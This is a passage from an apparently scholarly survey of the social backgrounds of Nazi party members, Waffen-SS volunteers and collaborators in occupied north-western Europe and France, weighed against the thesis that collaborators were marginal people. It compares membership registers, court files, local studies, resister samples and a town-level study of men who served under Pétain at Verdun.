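About 67 percent of everyone who had ever joined the party left before it dissolved in May 1945. Membership peaked at about 21,500 in March 1943, then fell to about 12,500 after a bad election result that month and as the war turned against Germany. Salaried employees were the most likely to leave (80 percent), followed by people in trade (75 percent). Just under 60 percent of farming people, housewives and students left. In the capital 76 percent left, compared with 55 percent in the countryside, even though country members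 had usually joined earlier and so had more time to leave.

This is close to what the thesis predicts about risk. A shopkeeper needs customers and a clerk has to get on with colleagues and a boss, while a farmer can sell his pigs without being liked. Those with more to lose socially seem to have left sooner. Those who stayed were not necessarily misfits. Farmers who stayed may have been more convinced, or they may have lived where the party was still respectable. The difference in departures also means that membership figures from May 1945 give salaried employees too little weight, since only 20% of those who had joined were still members, compared with more than 40% of farming people.

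Members who resigned gave their reasons on a form, and about half the surviving answers make sense. Djursaa omitted the answers from her analysis, so it doesn't show how many members resigned because of their neighbours and how many because of Stalingrad.

### The Norwegian file

The NS kept its own register. *Nasjonal Samling (NS) Riksøkonomiavdelingen*, Digitalarkivet's catalogue entry for material in the Norwegian national archives, lists it among the papers of the party's national finance department. Two series are arranged alphabetically by surname, one for settled cases and one for unsettled ones. Another card index lists members by county organisation and then by locality, down to individual neighbourhoods in Trondheim.

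The main statistical work on the party started from the records of 92,000 people whom the police investigated between 1945 and 1950, rather than from these cards. Botz and Myklebust (1981) describe this work, by a group at the University of Bergen, in *Comparative historical social research on European fascist movements*. Each record gives the date and place of birth, the occupation, the date of joining the NS and any sentence. Some of the 92,000 were profiteers or war criminals who had never joined. From 1969 onwards, about 20 students transferred the details of those who had joined to a computer file of 54,651 members.

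Unlike the Danish forms, the Norwegian file came through the police. This matters less than it might, because the police investigated people for membership alone and the file includes those whom prosecutors then let go. More than 60,000 people belonged to the NS at some time during the occupation, so the file covers at most about nine in ten of them. It is weakest for the years before the war, because the law covered only people who were members after 9 April 1940 and the police had no reason to open a case on somebody who had left in 1937.

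A great many early members of Nasjonal Samling (NS) had left before the occupation. Van den Berg writes that the early party included industrialists who wanted a party to protect their interests, as well as intellectuals drawn to National Socialism. It won 2.2 percent of the vote in 1933 and lost again in 1936. Johan Hjort, its second in command, then left with many of his followers after Quisling refused to give the provincial leaders more independence. By April 1940 the party probably had only a few hundred members, according to DigitaltMuseum. If the police file contains few of the industrialists and many of the diehards, the prewar members in it will look odder than the people who founded the party.

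The Bergen group invited researchers from a dozen countries to a conference in 1974, and Stein Ugelvik Larsen, Bernt Hagtvet and Jan Petter Myklebust published the results in 1980 as *Who Were the Fascists*. Its Danish chapter, by Djursaa and the historian Henning Poulsen, is based on the forms described above. Larsen summed up the Norwegian pattern in the title of a conference paper, *Higher Status formed the party — lower Status filled the ranks*, and Djursaa says her findings on class closely resemble his.

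Women in the NS were notably younger than the men, whereas in the DNSAP women and men joined at much the same ages. Schwaller says that the NS recruited among peasants, the middle classes and urban civil servants, and that 30 percent of its members were under 30. In Denmark, people between 15 and 30 made up 36 percent of the population aged 15 or over. If Norway's population was similar, the young were slightly underrepresented in the NS, with a ratio of about 0.8. Youth would then explain little of any apparent poverty among Norwegian members, so signs of poverty would deserve more attention there than in Denmark.

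The NS recruited peasants and civil servants, but to find out whether either group was overrepresented, we need to compare the members with the population around them. The Bergen researchers also built a database on the social structure of Norwegian municipalities between 1905 and 1940, which can be linked to the membership data to make that comparison for each municipality.

### How membership spread

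Larsen tried to explain the growth of the NS with the methods used for studying how an innovation or a rumour spreads. *The spread of nazism as a diffusion process* (1980) sets out the mathematics of such models and compares recruitment across occupations and regions. The basic idea is that people join partly because they know members. A common form of the model is

new members per month = (a + b × N/M) × (M − N)

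Here N is the current number of members and M is the number of people who might ever join. The term a stands for influences that reach everyone at once, such as radio or a change in the law, and b stands for contact with members. If only a matters, recruitment is fastest at the start and then slows. If only b matters, recruitment is slow at first because there are few members to meet, speeds up as membership grows, and slows again when most of the people who might join have done so.

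The NS's totals don't look like the result of contact alone. DigitaltMuseum gives about 22,000 members in December 1940 and a peak of 43,400 adults in November 1943. If the party had 500 members in April 1940 and could never have exceeded 45,000, a pure contact process that reached 22,000 by December would have brought it within 1,000 of that limit by the following August. The party actually took almost three years after December 1940 to reach 43,400. National events must have contributed a lot to the rush of 1940, most obviously the German victories and the decree of 25 September 1940 that banned every other party. The totals leave out people who had joined and left again, so they can't be used to measure precisely how much contact or national events contributed.

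Contact may still have decided who joined in a given place, and this affects how we should read a representation ratio. Imagine two trades with 1,000 men each, all equally willing to join. By accident the party starts with ten members in one trade and two in the other, and each of them brings in four colleagues. The party now has 50 members in the first trade and 10 in the second. Compared with the average of both, the first trade has a ratio of 1.7 and the second 0.3. An economic historian might look for the crisis that had ruined the first trade, when all that distinguished it was a persuasive furniture dealer. (One of the DNSAP's early leaders was in fact a furniture dealer, and another was a grocer.)

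Evidence from Germany supports this. According to the abstract of a 2026 study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The ‘Ordinary Men’ of the Nazi Party* (2026), later members came from the same communities, workplaces and families as earlier ones, even as the party as a whole grew more like the population.

If people joined mainly through others, loners should have been hard to recruit because they had nobody to bring them along. This counts against the claim that collaborators were isolated. It is compatible with the claim that they were poor, because poor people also have friends and colleagues, who are often poor themselves.

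### Before and after the invasion

Most wartime members of these parties joined after their country's defeat. The Danish figures come from Djursaa and the Norwegian figures from DigitaltMuseum. The Dutch figures are round numbers. The last column assumes that every prewar member stayed, so it gives the lowest possible share of members who joined after the defeat.

| | Members just before the invasion | Wartime peak | Share of peak members who joined after the invasion |
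|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 5,000 | 21,500 | at least 77% |
| Norway | a few hundred | 43,400 | about 99% |
| Netherlands | 30,000 | 100,000 | at least 70% |

Most people in a study of wartime members therefore knew they were joining the occupier's side, and in Norway nearly all of them did.

The prewar members fit the marginality thesis badly, at least in terms of money and class. In Denmark they were young, mostly male and often rural, and people of higher status joined early. Norway's prewar members included industrialists and intellectuals, and Quisling himself had been an officer, a diplomat and minister of defence. This doesn't show that the founders were well liked or contented. Joining a tiny party modelled on a threatening neighbour was odd, and Djursaa considers that contradiction the most basic reason why Danish Nazism failed. But holding odd opinions is different from having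 a poor social position, and the early members' oddness doesn't show up in their jobs.

The wartime recruits fit the thesis somewhat better, because they ranked lower socially. Their lower rank has two explanations besides the one the thesis offers. First, any party that starts among the better off and grows will recruit further down the social scale, because there are more people there. Second, occupation changed the rewards of joining as well as the risks. The NS became the official state party in 1942 and could hand out posts. De Jonge's remark about Dutch job-hunters concerns such rewards.

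The Danish government, unlike Norway's, stayed in office and gave the Germans enough of what they wanted, so the DNSAP never got power and had few posts to offer. If job-hunting explained the fall in status, the fall should have been smaller in Denmark than in Norway. Yet Djursaa found much the same pattern as Larsen. That makes ambition a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, since many Danes who joined in 1940 must have expected the party to take over. Before the 1943 election, in which it won three seats, the party spoke confidently of winning 20.

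The party's growth alone explains the pattern well, and the voting figures from Copenhagen support this explanation. Comparing recruits from different years of the occupation could distinguish the effect of growth from that of fear of the neighbours. If fear kept well-placed people out, the recruits of 1944 should rank clearly lower socially than those of 1940, and growth couldn't explain the difference because the party was shrinking by then. Djursaa's data would allow this test because each form has an occupation and a date, but her published table divides members only at the end of 1940.

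Until the invasion, the Dutch government banned civil servants from the NSB, which kept out teachers, postmen and policemen who wanted to keep their jobs. The occupation removed that obstacle, so the wartime intake should contain more people with secure posts and a pension even if the party had attracted the same kinds of people throughout. A rise in their share would not prove that the party had become more respectable, and their absence in 1937 does not prove that it consisted of failures.

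The Danish evidence mostly supports the idea that parties became more typical of the population as they grew. Between the early 1930s and the end of the war, the members' age and sex and the class of the party's voters all moved towards the national average. But the ages became more typical because members grew older and young ones left. The party was also smaller in 1945 than in 1943, so growth can't fully explain the change.

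### The armed volunteers

Fighting for Germany was a much bigger step than paying party dues, and fewer people took it. About 6,000 Danes served in the Waffen-SS, as Therkildsen (2018) notes in a thesis on how Danes have written about them. *Legion Norge*, a study of the Norwegian volunteers, gives a similar number for Norway, including about 2,300 in a separate national unit. Carrein (1999), in *De Vlaamse Oostfronters*, puts the number of Flemings at around 10,000. The Dutch were the largest group from occupied north-western Europe, with about 25,000 men.

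The number of volunteers was not proportional to the size of the parties. There were about 28 Danish volunteers for every 100 members the DNSAP had at its peak, and 25 Dutch ones for every 100 in the NSB, but only 14 in Norway. Schwaller reports that the plan for the Norwegian Legion was to recruit 30,000 men, and that two months into the campaign it had 1,700. Many Norwegians were willing to join the party but not to fight. Volunteers are therefore not a cross-section of party members, and the party's profile can't be used to describe them. Even in Germany, where party members came to resemble the population, Marginal Revolution's abstract describes SS members as still younger, better educated and more fanatical.

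For a long time, historians had little evidence to work with. Carrein writes that ideas about the Flemings' motives and social background had been largely speculation for lack of decent sources. Christensen, Poulsen and Smith, who had earlier written a book about the Danish volunteers, *Under hagekors og Dannebrog*, remarked in their article on the Norwegian Legion that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed the Norwegian soldiers.

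The sources that historians have found since then all over-represent some kinds of volunteer. Carrein used papers of the Waffen-SS welfare office for Flanders and Wallonia, which had been thought lost until some of them turned up in Russia. They contain information about the volunteers' social and political past, but a welfare office deals mainly with soldiers' families. If it opened files mainly for men with a wife, children or parents to support, the volunteers most likely to be missing are single men with no relatives, who matter most to the marginality thesis. The files would then make Flemish volunteers look more settled than they were.

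Evertjan van Roekel studied the Dutch volunteers using diaries and penal files from the CABR, according to *Nederlanders in de Waffen-SS*, the bookseller Hoeksteen Boekhandel's description of his book. The penal files leave out many of the dead. Diaries have the advantage that their writers weren't addressing a judge, but a man who kept a diary on the eastern front probably had more schooling than the average soldier and a stronger sense that he was taking part in something important. A collection of diaries is therefore likely to contain too many believers and too few men who signed up for the pay.

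Recruiters also introduced bias, because they turned away many applicants and officially barred men with criminal records. If 20 percent of applicants had a record, and recruiters accepted a quarter of these men and 56 percent of the others, half of all applicants would get in. Only 10 percent of the accepted men would have a record, half the share among applicants. Medical examinations would have a similar effect by removing men whose poor health also kept them out of steady work.

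The size of the bias must have varied, because a recruiter who needs 30,000 men and has 1,700 can't be choosy. Men who enlisted when Germany was short of soldiers may therefore resemble the applicants more closely than the early volunteers do. If later volunteers have more convictions, that could reflect laxer recruiting rather than a different sort of applicant.

Family and community ties are easier to establish than motives. The clearest Danish case is the German minority, which encouraged its men to volunteer. Its party received 15,000 votes in 1939, less than 1 percent of the national electorate, yet 28 percent of the men in Klüwer's sample of convicted soldiers came from the minority. The sample doesn't represent all volunteers, but the gap is too large for any plausible correction to eliminate.

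Swanström, who studied comradeship among the Finnish SS men, describes the opposite kind of family background. Germany had not occupied Finland, so these volunteers were not betraying their country to an invader. A considerable share of them had grown up without a father, and Swanström suggests that they were looking for male authority and a sense of belonging. But Finland's civil war in 1918 killed more than 35,000 people, most of them men, and many boys of the volunteers' generation had no father, so the share in the SS may not have been unusual.

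## Local studies comparing members with neighbours and resisters

Membership forms record a man's age and occupation, but not whether his neighbours still greeted him. To find that out, historians have to follow the members in one place through letters, diaries and witness statements. Some have also compared collaborators with resisters, who took similar risks for the other side. These studies cover far fewer people than the registers and court statistics, but in much more detail.

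### Party members in Amsterdam

Damsma and Schumacher read 45 personal files on NSB members in Amsterdam, drawn from the CABR and the foundation that supervised released collaborators. They also used police records, reports by the NSB's intelligence service, diaries of members and non-members, and the wartime volumes of *De Daad*, the party's internal newspaper for the city.

Damsma and Schumacher don't explain how they chose the 45 files. If they preferred files with plenty of testimony, they will have selected members who knew a lot of people, because a member without friends left few witnesses. At least 25 of the 45 members wore the party badge, but even if the sample was random, the share of all Amsterdam members who wore it could be from about 40 to 70 percent.

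However, these studies were testing De Jonge's claim that NSB members were completely isolated, and a few well-documented exceptions are enough to refute it. Those exceptions can't show what proportion of members kept their friends.

Most of the 45 were open about their politics. All went to at least one meeting, at least 26 wore a uniform, three in five hung out a flag on National Socialist holidays, and two thirds sold the party's weekly or collected dues. These figures may overstate how visible the average member was, since a uniform was evidence against a suspect and witnesses had reason to mention it.

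The party kept its members busy. In 1944 the Amsterdam district held 543 closed meetings, 165 social evenings, 155 discussion evenings, 66 public meetings and 29 film nights. It was not unusual for half of a neighbourhood group to attend a talk. In the summer of 1943, about 7 percent of members in the southern part of the city went out selling the weekly in any given week. If each seller went out every fifth week, about 35 percent of members took part. That fits the files, in which at least a third of members sold the paper.

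Sales rose again during a campaign in the autumn of 1943 and peaked in the spring of 1944, when joining the German side no longer looked advantageous. Damsma and Schumacher take this as a sign that many members believed in the cause, though they add that some may have carried on because they saw no way back. People who wanted only the benefits found membership tiresome. One shoemaker joined because he thought a cautious link with the pro-German side might prove useful. He refused to march and considered meetings a waste of time unless they were about shoemaking. His group leader kept pressing him, and he resigned within a few months.

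This evidence counts against the idea that members were mostly job-hunters, but it doesn't rule out loneliness as a motive, since lonely people could also be keen newspaper sellers. The party offered them company. It ran choirs, knitting clubs, boat trips, holidays and a weekly hour at a swimming pool, and in the cold winter of 1941–42 its women's organisation opened its house every evening to members who couldn't afford to heat their own homes. These things were presumably worth most to people who had no other company. Members seldom gave such reasons in court, where wanting company would have been a poor excuse for joining a treasonous party.

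### Colleagues, relatives and customers

Damsma and Schumacher suggest studying members' dealings with outsiders separately in local government, private life and trade, since a man could be an outcast in one and welcome in another.

In local government, members had more contact with other people than before the war, because the Germans gave them posts and the existing staff had to work with them. This contact is weak evidence that anyone liked them, but some people evidently did. A Jewish communist who later lost his job under the Nazis' policies wrote in his diary in 1941 that he got on well with two NSB members in his department, especially one of them.

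The contrasts were sharper in private life. Relatives usually put up with a member's politics, although some families broke apart. One student who was fairly active in the party kept living with his strongly anti-German parents. The Amsterdam minister Ekering recruited for the party and gave the Hitler salute outside his church after a wedding. Yet a man in the resistance wrote to Ekering's wife that he had visited the couple regularly during the occupation. Ekering knew about the man's illegal work, and the man had told his own parents to turn to Ekering if the Germans arrested him.

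The NSB urged members to buy from one another and circulated lists of approved shops, but many members did business with outsiders anyway. A housekeeper who had worked for the same family for forty years joined the party, and her employers kept her on even though they opposed it. A women's choir kept its National Socialist conductor.

Some of this friendliness may have been caution, since people who feared that an NSB member might report them had reason to be polite as well as to keep their distance. Ekering's visitor is a stronger example of real friendliness, because a man who merely feared him would not have counted on his help.

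Some NSB members did face shunning and violence. Opponents smashed members' windows every week, and the resistance tried several times to kill members. An eighteen-year-old from an NSB family mentioned hardly anyone in his diary except relatives and friends who also belonged. One factory worker was the only member at his workplace, and his colleagues sent him notes threatening to hang him and threw a piece of iron at his head. He often sat crying in his manager's office.

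The factory worker was the only member in his family, but he still saw his relatives, some of whom were hiding people from the Germans. He never betrayed the Jews at his brother-in-law's house, though he did betray the colleagues who had tormented him. He would look like an isolated collaborator to a historian who had only his employer's testimony.

Members whose neighbours avoided them could also find another baker or café more easily in a city. In a village they had nowhere else to go, unless many of their neighbours had joined too. Damsma and Schumacher therefore call for research in other places. Damsma later wrote a full social history of Dutch National Socialist collaborators, *Nazis in the Netherlands* (2013).

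### Letters to the prosecutor

In *Enkel en alleen in dit geval*, Grevers looked for letters of support in a larger sample of case files. For lighter cases, she took about every 1,300th of the prosecutors' 280,000 files, 215 in all. Most of these suspects were accused of NSB membership, and prosecutors usually dropped the case within two years. Just over 30 percent of the files contained at least one letter in the suspect's favour. For serious cases, such as betrayal and violence, she used 287 files from the special court in Leeuwarden, and nearly 25 percent of them contained such a letter.

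Damsma and Schumacher cite an earlier thesis by Grevers for a stronger claim, that about 30 percent of collaborators had a letter from someone who wasn't a member. But close relatives, above all parents and wives, wrote by far the most letters she found. A wife who wasn't a member could still have written because she needed her husband's wages. The share of collaborators with a letter from someone outside the family is presumably well below 30 percent.

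Letters from neighbours, employers, teachers and clergymen are more useful here, though the suspect's family or lawyer had often asked for them. In August 1945, 34 people signed a letter for a local boy who had joined the SS. They added that his mother would be very glad if the authorities helped her. Some may have signed out of pity, but a family that could collect 34 signatures that summer was not cut off from its neighbours.

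The suspects without letters weren't necessarily friendless. Women were a quarter of the internees in October 1945 but only about 7 percent of the suspects with letters. Grevers suggests that women faced lighter accusations and went home sooner, so nobody needed to write for them. The same must apply to many men. It's also not known how often people wrote for ordinary criminals, so it's hard to say whether 30 percent is a lot.

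The content of the letters often seems to support the marginality thesis. Most were about young men, and teachers and ministers described neglectful parents, years of unemployment and limited intelligence. One headmaster wrote that his former pupil had been torn between good and evil at home and had seized the chance to become somebody. Like defendants' own claims of hardship, such descriptions were meant to help the suspect. Counting them would suggest that collaborators were misfits, but the same letters show that these young men had people willing to speak up for them. The second finding is safer because it depends only on neighbours having signed the letters, whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

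### Did isolation come before membership?

Wartime accounts of shunning may even count against the marginality thesis. De Jong wrote that members as a rule broke with their friends and acquaintances, which implies that they had friends when they joined the NSB.

An invented example shows how wartime evidence can mislead. Suppose that 10 percent of all adults in a city had no close ties in 1939, and that the same was true of those who later joined the party. If 30 percent of the other members then lost their friends because they had joined, 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 percent of members would be isolated by 1943. Members would be almost four times as likely to be isolated as other people, even though isolated people had been no more likely to join.

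For members who joined early, even 1939 is too late a starting point. In the mid-1930s, politicians and churches set out to isolate the NSB, and from 1936 the Catholic Church refused its members the sacraments. A Catholic who had joined in 1934 could have lost his place in his parish long before the Germans came.

The best evidence from Amsterdam about members' lives before joining concerns those who joined after the invasion of May 1940. Damsma and Schumacher found that many of them had sympathised with the party for years, and some had secretly worked for it. They had held back because they were civil servants or because their church disapproved. The risk of losing their jobs or congregations deterred them, which is consistent with the marginality thesis, but after the invasion they joined even though they had not become more marginal.

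Ties that survived the war are also informative. The housekeeper's forty years with one family began long before the NSB existed, and many friendships that lasted through the occupation were older than the membership. The files can't show how many members had no such ties to begin with.

Isolation may matter more for what people did after they joined. A member who had lost his old friends had only the party left for company, which made resigning harder. The factory worker's case suggests that bullying could also turn a member into an informer. Both effects would make committed or dangerous collaborators look isolated, even if loneliness had nothing to do with their decision to join. Damsma and Schumacher think a mixture of idealism, opportunism and social networks led people to join.

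### Resisters in Marseille

Comparing collaborators with resisters helps to show which traits were particular to collaborators and which were shared by people who took either side. Jankowski (1991) made this comparison for France in *In Defense of Fiction*, using evidence mostly from Marseille and the surrounding region. He read the files of the courts that tried collaborators after the liberation, and the records on resisters kept by the police of the Vichy government, which ran France's internal affairs under German supervision.

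The resisters Jankowski studied were rarely unemployed or criminal. Of 298 people arrested in Marseille for agitation against Vichy or the Germans between July 1940 and December 1941, 16 were out of work. In a second sample of 313 people whom Vichy interned in Provence for political reasons, 8 were out of work, including 5 housewives, and 9 had a criminal record. Jankowski concludes that collaborators often came from the margins of society and resisters seldom did.

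He has no matching percentages for the collaborators. He cites their court files and other historians' studies, including one that found a "sub-proletariat" among the shock troops of the Milice, Vichy's paramilitary police, in the department of Ariège. Without a count, these descriptions don't show how much the collaborators differed from the resisters. If 5 percent of the resisters were unemployed, the figure for party members and volunteers could have been 8 percent or 40.

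Even with that figure, a third group would be missing. The invented percentages below show the unemployed share of each group in three situations.

| | Collaborators | Resisters | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only collaborators are marginal | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Activists on both sides are marginal | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Resisters are unusually settled | 15% | 5% | 15% |

Jankowski's figures make the second situation unlikely for the resisters he sampled, at least with regard to work and crime. The figures can't be used to tell the first situation from the third.

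These resisters may have been unusually likely to have jobs. Vichy was particularly keen to arrest communists, which Jankowski gives as the reason for the many workers in his Provence sample. Police also noticed people who went on strike, which only someone with a job can do. Some resisters had done very little. Police interned one woman, a cleaner in a German-occupied hospital, for a month after she said that Hitler was evil and ate well without working. The 298 arrests also date from the first eighteen months of the occupation, whereas many of the collaborators joined in 1943 or 1944. The unemployed and rootless may have been more common in the resistance later.

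Emmanuel d'Astier de la Vigerie, who had led the resistance movement Libération, said in the documentary *The Sorrow and the Pity* that only the maladjusted could have joined the resistance. Jankowski rejects this because resisters sought out like-minded people and often joined through groups they already belonged to. Socialist sections re-formed without orders, and army officers reassembled after the Germans dissolved their units. In Clermont-Ferrand, professors and students of the exiled University of Strasbourg supplied leaders and recruits for several movements.

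Whether resisters count as marginal therefore depends on what the word means. They were not generally poor, and their leaders were often well off. Thirty of the thirty-one regional commissioners the resistance appointed were bourgeois, as were 141 of 173 lay members of the Christian movement Témoignage Chrétien. But communists and Jews were prominent in the resistance, and refugees from Alsace and Lorraine helped recruit for it. These groups were outsiders in Vichy France, but they had strong communities of their own, much like the German minority in southern Denmark.

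Class does not clearly separate collaborators from resisters. Jankowski calls the data on occupations a muddle. In Ille-et-Vilaine, shopkeepers were numerous in both groups. Studies of collaborators in four other departments found varying mixtures of workers, lower-middle-class people and the unemployed. Police in Estampes, near Versailles, listed French people who had worked for the Germans and found nothing else unusual about them. The list included 28 artisans, 24 unskilled workers, 18 skilled workers, 16 service employees and 5 professional or managerial employees.

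Jankowski writes that most collaborators cared neither for ideas nor for any group, but he is counting maids, drivers and gardeners who worked for the German army and were not collaborationists. The prewar members of the Parti Populaire Français (PPF), the main collaborationist party in Marseille, are a better test of the marginality thesis. Jankowski reports that they had a recognisable base in particular neighbourhoods, occupations and ethnic groups, which suggests they were far from rootless. He thinks many of them left as the party gradually turned to collaboration and different people joined.

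The military volunteers fit the thesis better. Jankowski's evidence suggests that about a quarter of the Marseille men who joined the French anti-Bolshevik legion, and a fifth of those who joined the French Waffen-SS, enlisted mainly to get away. One seventeen-year-old had grown up in state homes and had just come out of prison for black-market dealing. Another volunteer had lost his job and quarrelled with his mother and stepfather. These troubles came before enlistment, but by the same estimates, most volunteers had other main reasons for joining.

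Jankowski also calls the collaborator "the quintessential loner", which is hard to reconcile with some of his own cases. A barman joined the PPF because his customers suggested it, a carpenter because a colleague did, and a student through his parents' friendship with the local leader. The contrast with resisters may come partly from the sources. Much of what Jankowski knows about resisters' networks comes from histories of their movements, which describe who recruited whom, while a court file covers one defendant and what he did. Damsma and Schumacher looked for collaborators' ties to other people and found many.

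### A Belgian study of both sides

Verfaillie's *Mis au bagne de la Nation* treats resisters and collaborators in Belgium as two ends of one range of behaviour. It covers the First World War, when Germany also occupied most of the country, so it's useful mainly as a model for making the comparison. Verfaillie defined both groups by imprisonment. The Germans had imprisoned the 343 resisters, and the 305 collaborators had been in Belgian prisons between 1918 and 1925, some without ever being convicted.

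He also used a second source to check each group. Prison doctors had written detailed files on 145 of the collaborators, but they had chosen prisoners who interested them medically, which could easily make collaborators seem abnormal. He therefore added 160 cases from prison registers, which included everyone held for more than three months. For the resisters, he drew 105 people at random from a German list of Belgian political prisoners, keeping the proportions of the different offences. The other 238 came from government forms for deportees and former prisoners in two cities, one medium-sized town and 36 villages.

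Verfaillie's report, written before he had finished his conclusions, describes collaboration as largely a struggle over scarce resources. About half of it was denunciation and almost a third was economic. Barely 10 percent was political help to the enemy, which came from an intellectual elite. If his sample has the same mix, only about 30 of the 305 collaborators were political. The average collaborator may therefore have acted out of material need, even though the political collaborators, the nearest equivalent to collaborationists, were educated people committed to a cause.

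Resisters had political motives more often, but what they did also depended on their class and age. The Germans imprisoned workers mainly for resisting forced labour, and caught many men of military age trying to cross into the Netherlands to join the Belgian army. Most leaders of the spy networks came from the upper classes. A large share of workers among the prisoners would therefore reflect whom the Germans forced to work more than who was willing to resist.

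Defining both groups by imprisonment makes them easier to compare, but different police forces made the arrests, and neither sample includes anyone from the large population in between. So the study shows that people from different classes resisted and collaborated in different ways, but it doesn't settle whether either group was more marginal than ordinary Belgians.

### The part played by chance

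In Louis Malle's film *Lacombe, Lucien* (1974), a young French peasant tries to join the resistance, which turns him down. One night after curfew, a punctured bicycle tyre leaves him outside the local headquarters of the German police's French helpers. They take him in, and he becomes one of them. Malle said that Lucien might just as well have become a resister. If this was true of most collaborators, their backgrounds should be much like those of resisters, even if both groups differed from everyone else.

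Jankowski tests the idea on men trying to avoid forced labour in Germany, since both sides offered them a way out. From late 1942, thousands fled into the hills, and some joined the maquis, the armed resistance bands. Joining a collaborationist party normally brought exemption, and possibly up to a third of the Milice's members in Marseille joined for that reason. Recruiters for both sides listened for complaints in cafés.

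Officials described men on both sides in similar terms. In May 1943, gendarmes arrested a group of fugitives in a farmhouse in the Esterel hills and called them fearful, gentle and easily led. Two years later, a court psychologist said much the same about a Marseille drifter who had joined the PPF when the labour service came for him in a dance hall. All these prisoners had good reason to seem harmless, but the resemblance makes it doubtful that a psychologist could have predicted which side each man would join.

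Jankowski nevertheless calls accident "a seductive half-truth". He argues that a chance meeting could offer a man a choice, but that different kinds of people took up each offer. His evidence is that most conscripts who fled did not join the maquis. In the Jura, about half of the conscripts fled and perhaps a fifth of those joined, or one conscript in ten. Around Toulouse, a fifth fled and a quarter of those joined, or one in twenty. He infers that the few who joined had more conviction than the rest.

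That may be so, but the figures don't separate willingness from opportunity. Someone with equal conviction but no contact in the resistance would have ended up hiding on a farm. Jankowski also points out that the new maquisards mostly adapted to military discipline, while men who had joined the PPF to escape forced labour avoided its meetings. This may be because a man living in a camp in the hills had to take part or leave, whereas a PPF member could sign up and go home.

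Some people did change sides. A nineteen-year-old from Grenoble joined the Waffen-SS after a quarrel with his father, though he had earlier tried to reach the Free French in Algeria and had broken a suspected collaborator's window. Robby van Eetvelde's *De weg van Vlaamse 'daders' naar de Gestapo* (2009), a study of Flemish interpreters for the German security police in Antwerp, identifies four main groups: former resisters, opportunists, ideological perpetrators and "traditional" collaborators. Money was not the primary motive. Some of the former resisters may have changed sides after the Germans caught them, in which case coercion rather than accident would explain the change.

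Chance meetings are also more likely for some people than for others. A man who spent his evenings in the dance halls of Marseille was more likely to meet a PPF recruiter than a farmhand in the Cévennes was, and the farmhand was closer to the maquis. The group could therefore have a distinctive background even if each member joined by chance. That background would reflect where people spent their time, and not necessarily a weak character or a wish for revenge.

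Having a family could also push a man towards the collaborators. One member of the Milice told the court that he had joined to avoid being sent to Germany, because his widowed mother, his wife, their six-month-old baby, his sister and a grand-nephew all lived off his work. He had a motive to stress this, but the court could check who depended on him. He could hardly have supported them from the maquis, whereas joining the Milice let him stay and keep supporting them. Under the marginality thesis, men with families to protect should have kept away from the occupier's side, but the threat of forced labour gave this man a family reason to join it.

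## Large name lists linked to other records

Studies of one city can follow a few dozen people closely, but that is too few to show whether collaborators in general were poorer or lonelier than their neighbours. Long name lists cover tens or hundreds of thousands of people, but often give little more than a name, a date of birth and an address. To find out where these people stood in society, researchers use record linkage, which means finding the same people in records made for another purpose, such as a census, a tax roll or an army register.

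Historians can link a listed name to other records of the same person, or only to the place where that person lived. Suppose a list of suspects includes a Pieter Bakker, born in Zwolle on 3 May 1907. If a historian finds the same man in a tax roll of 1938, she knows what he earned before the war and can compare him with other men of his age in Zwolle. When the records are too thin for this, she can calculate what share of each town's population is on the list and look for what distinguishes the towns where the share is high. Counting by town is much easier, but it can't show which kinds of people within a town collaborated.

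### The towns whose men served under Pétain

Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023), in *Heroes and Villains*, counted French collaborators by town to test whether a shared war hero had led people to collaborate. The hero was Philippe Pétain, the head of the Vichy government, who had become famous for defending Verdun against the Germans in 1916. Most French infantry regiments took a turn in that battle. Each had a home district, and the order in which the army sent them apparently had nothing to do with politics there. Pétain commanded the battle directly only until he was promoted at the start of May, so some towns' regiments fought under him and others under his successors. Of the 153 line regiments that served at Verdun, 92 did so under Pétain, and 57 percent of French municipalities had sent men to at least one of those 92.

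If the order of rotation really was arbitrary, towns whose men served under Pétain should have differed from the others only by chance in 1914. A consistent difference in the 1940s would then probably be due to that service.

The names come from a list of collaborators that the economists attribute to French army intelligence. It includes party members, paramilitaries and volunteers for the German forces. *The influence of heroic networks*, a summary for general readers by Cagé, Grosjean and Jha, says that the list isn't public and that Dominique Lormier, who had written about it, gave them access. The list has an average of 2.42 people per municipality, or about 85,000 in all.

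In simplified form, the main equation is

log(listed collaborators per head) = β × (service at Verdun under Pétain) + γ × (service at Verdun at all) + department + population and votes before 1914

The department term limits the comparison to towns in the same department, the French equivalent of a county. The term for any service at Verdun separates Pétain's influence from that of the battle. The estimate of β is about 0.07, so towns whose men had served under Pétain had about 7 percent more listed collaborators per head than similar towns in the same department. Other versions of the calculation give up to 9 percent.

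The online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* also corrects for similarities between neighbouring towns. The most cautious correction gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 percent. The article also gives the difference as 0.598 collaborators per municipality, which is a quarter of the mean rather than 7 percent. The two figures must measure slightly different things, perhaps because large towns count for more in an average of raw numbers.

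Election results show a similar pattern. The two groups of towns voted alike in 1914. In 1919 the left's share was 11.1 percent lower in the towns whose men had served under Pétain, and in the first round of the 1936 election the right's share was 7.7 percent higher there. Two days before the second round, Pétain spoke against the left in a front-page interview, and these towns then swung about 7 percentage points from left to right compared with the others.

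### Was it a fair lottery?

Service under Pétain was not randomly distributed across France as a whole. Towns whose men served under him were on average more than a degree colder than the others, which shows that they were unevenly spread across the country. Within departments, this temperature difference almost disappears. The appendix compares the two groups of towns on 46 historical or natural characteristics, from literacy to soil acidity. Within departments, three of these differences are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

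One of the three matters for the marginality thesis. In 1872, unemployment was about 3 percentage points higher in the main towns whose men later served under Pétain, and the average across all main towns was only 2 percent. This is probably a coincidence, since the figures are from two generations earlier, but a comparison of unemployment in the 1930s would have been reassuring.

French historians objected that by 1916 the regiments no longer consisted of local men. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in a blog post also called *Heroes and Villains*, relays their example of Châteauroux, the home of the 90th infantry regiment. Among infantrymen of the class of 1914 who had passed through the Châteauroux recruiting office and died by the end of 1916, only 10 percent were in the 90th when they died. The regiment's dead from that class included more men from Limoges than from Châteauroux.

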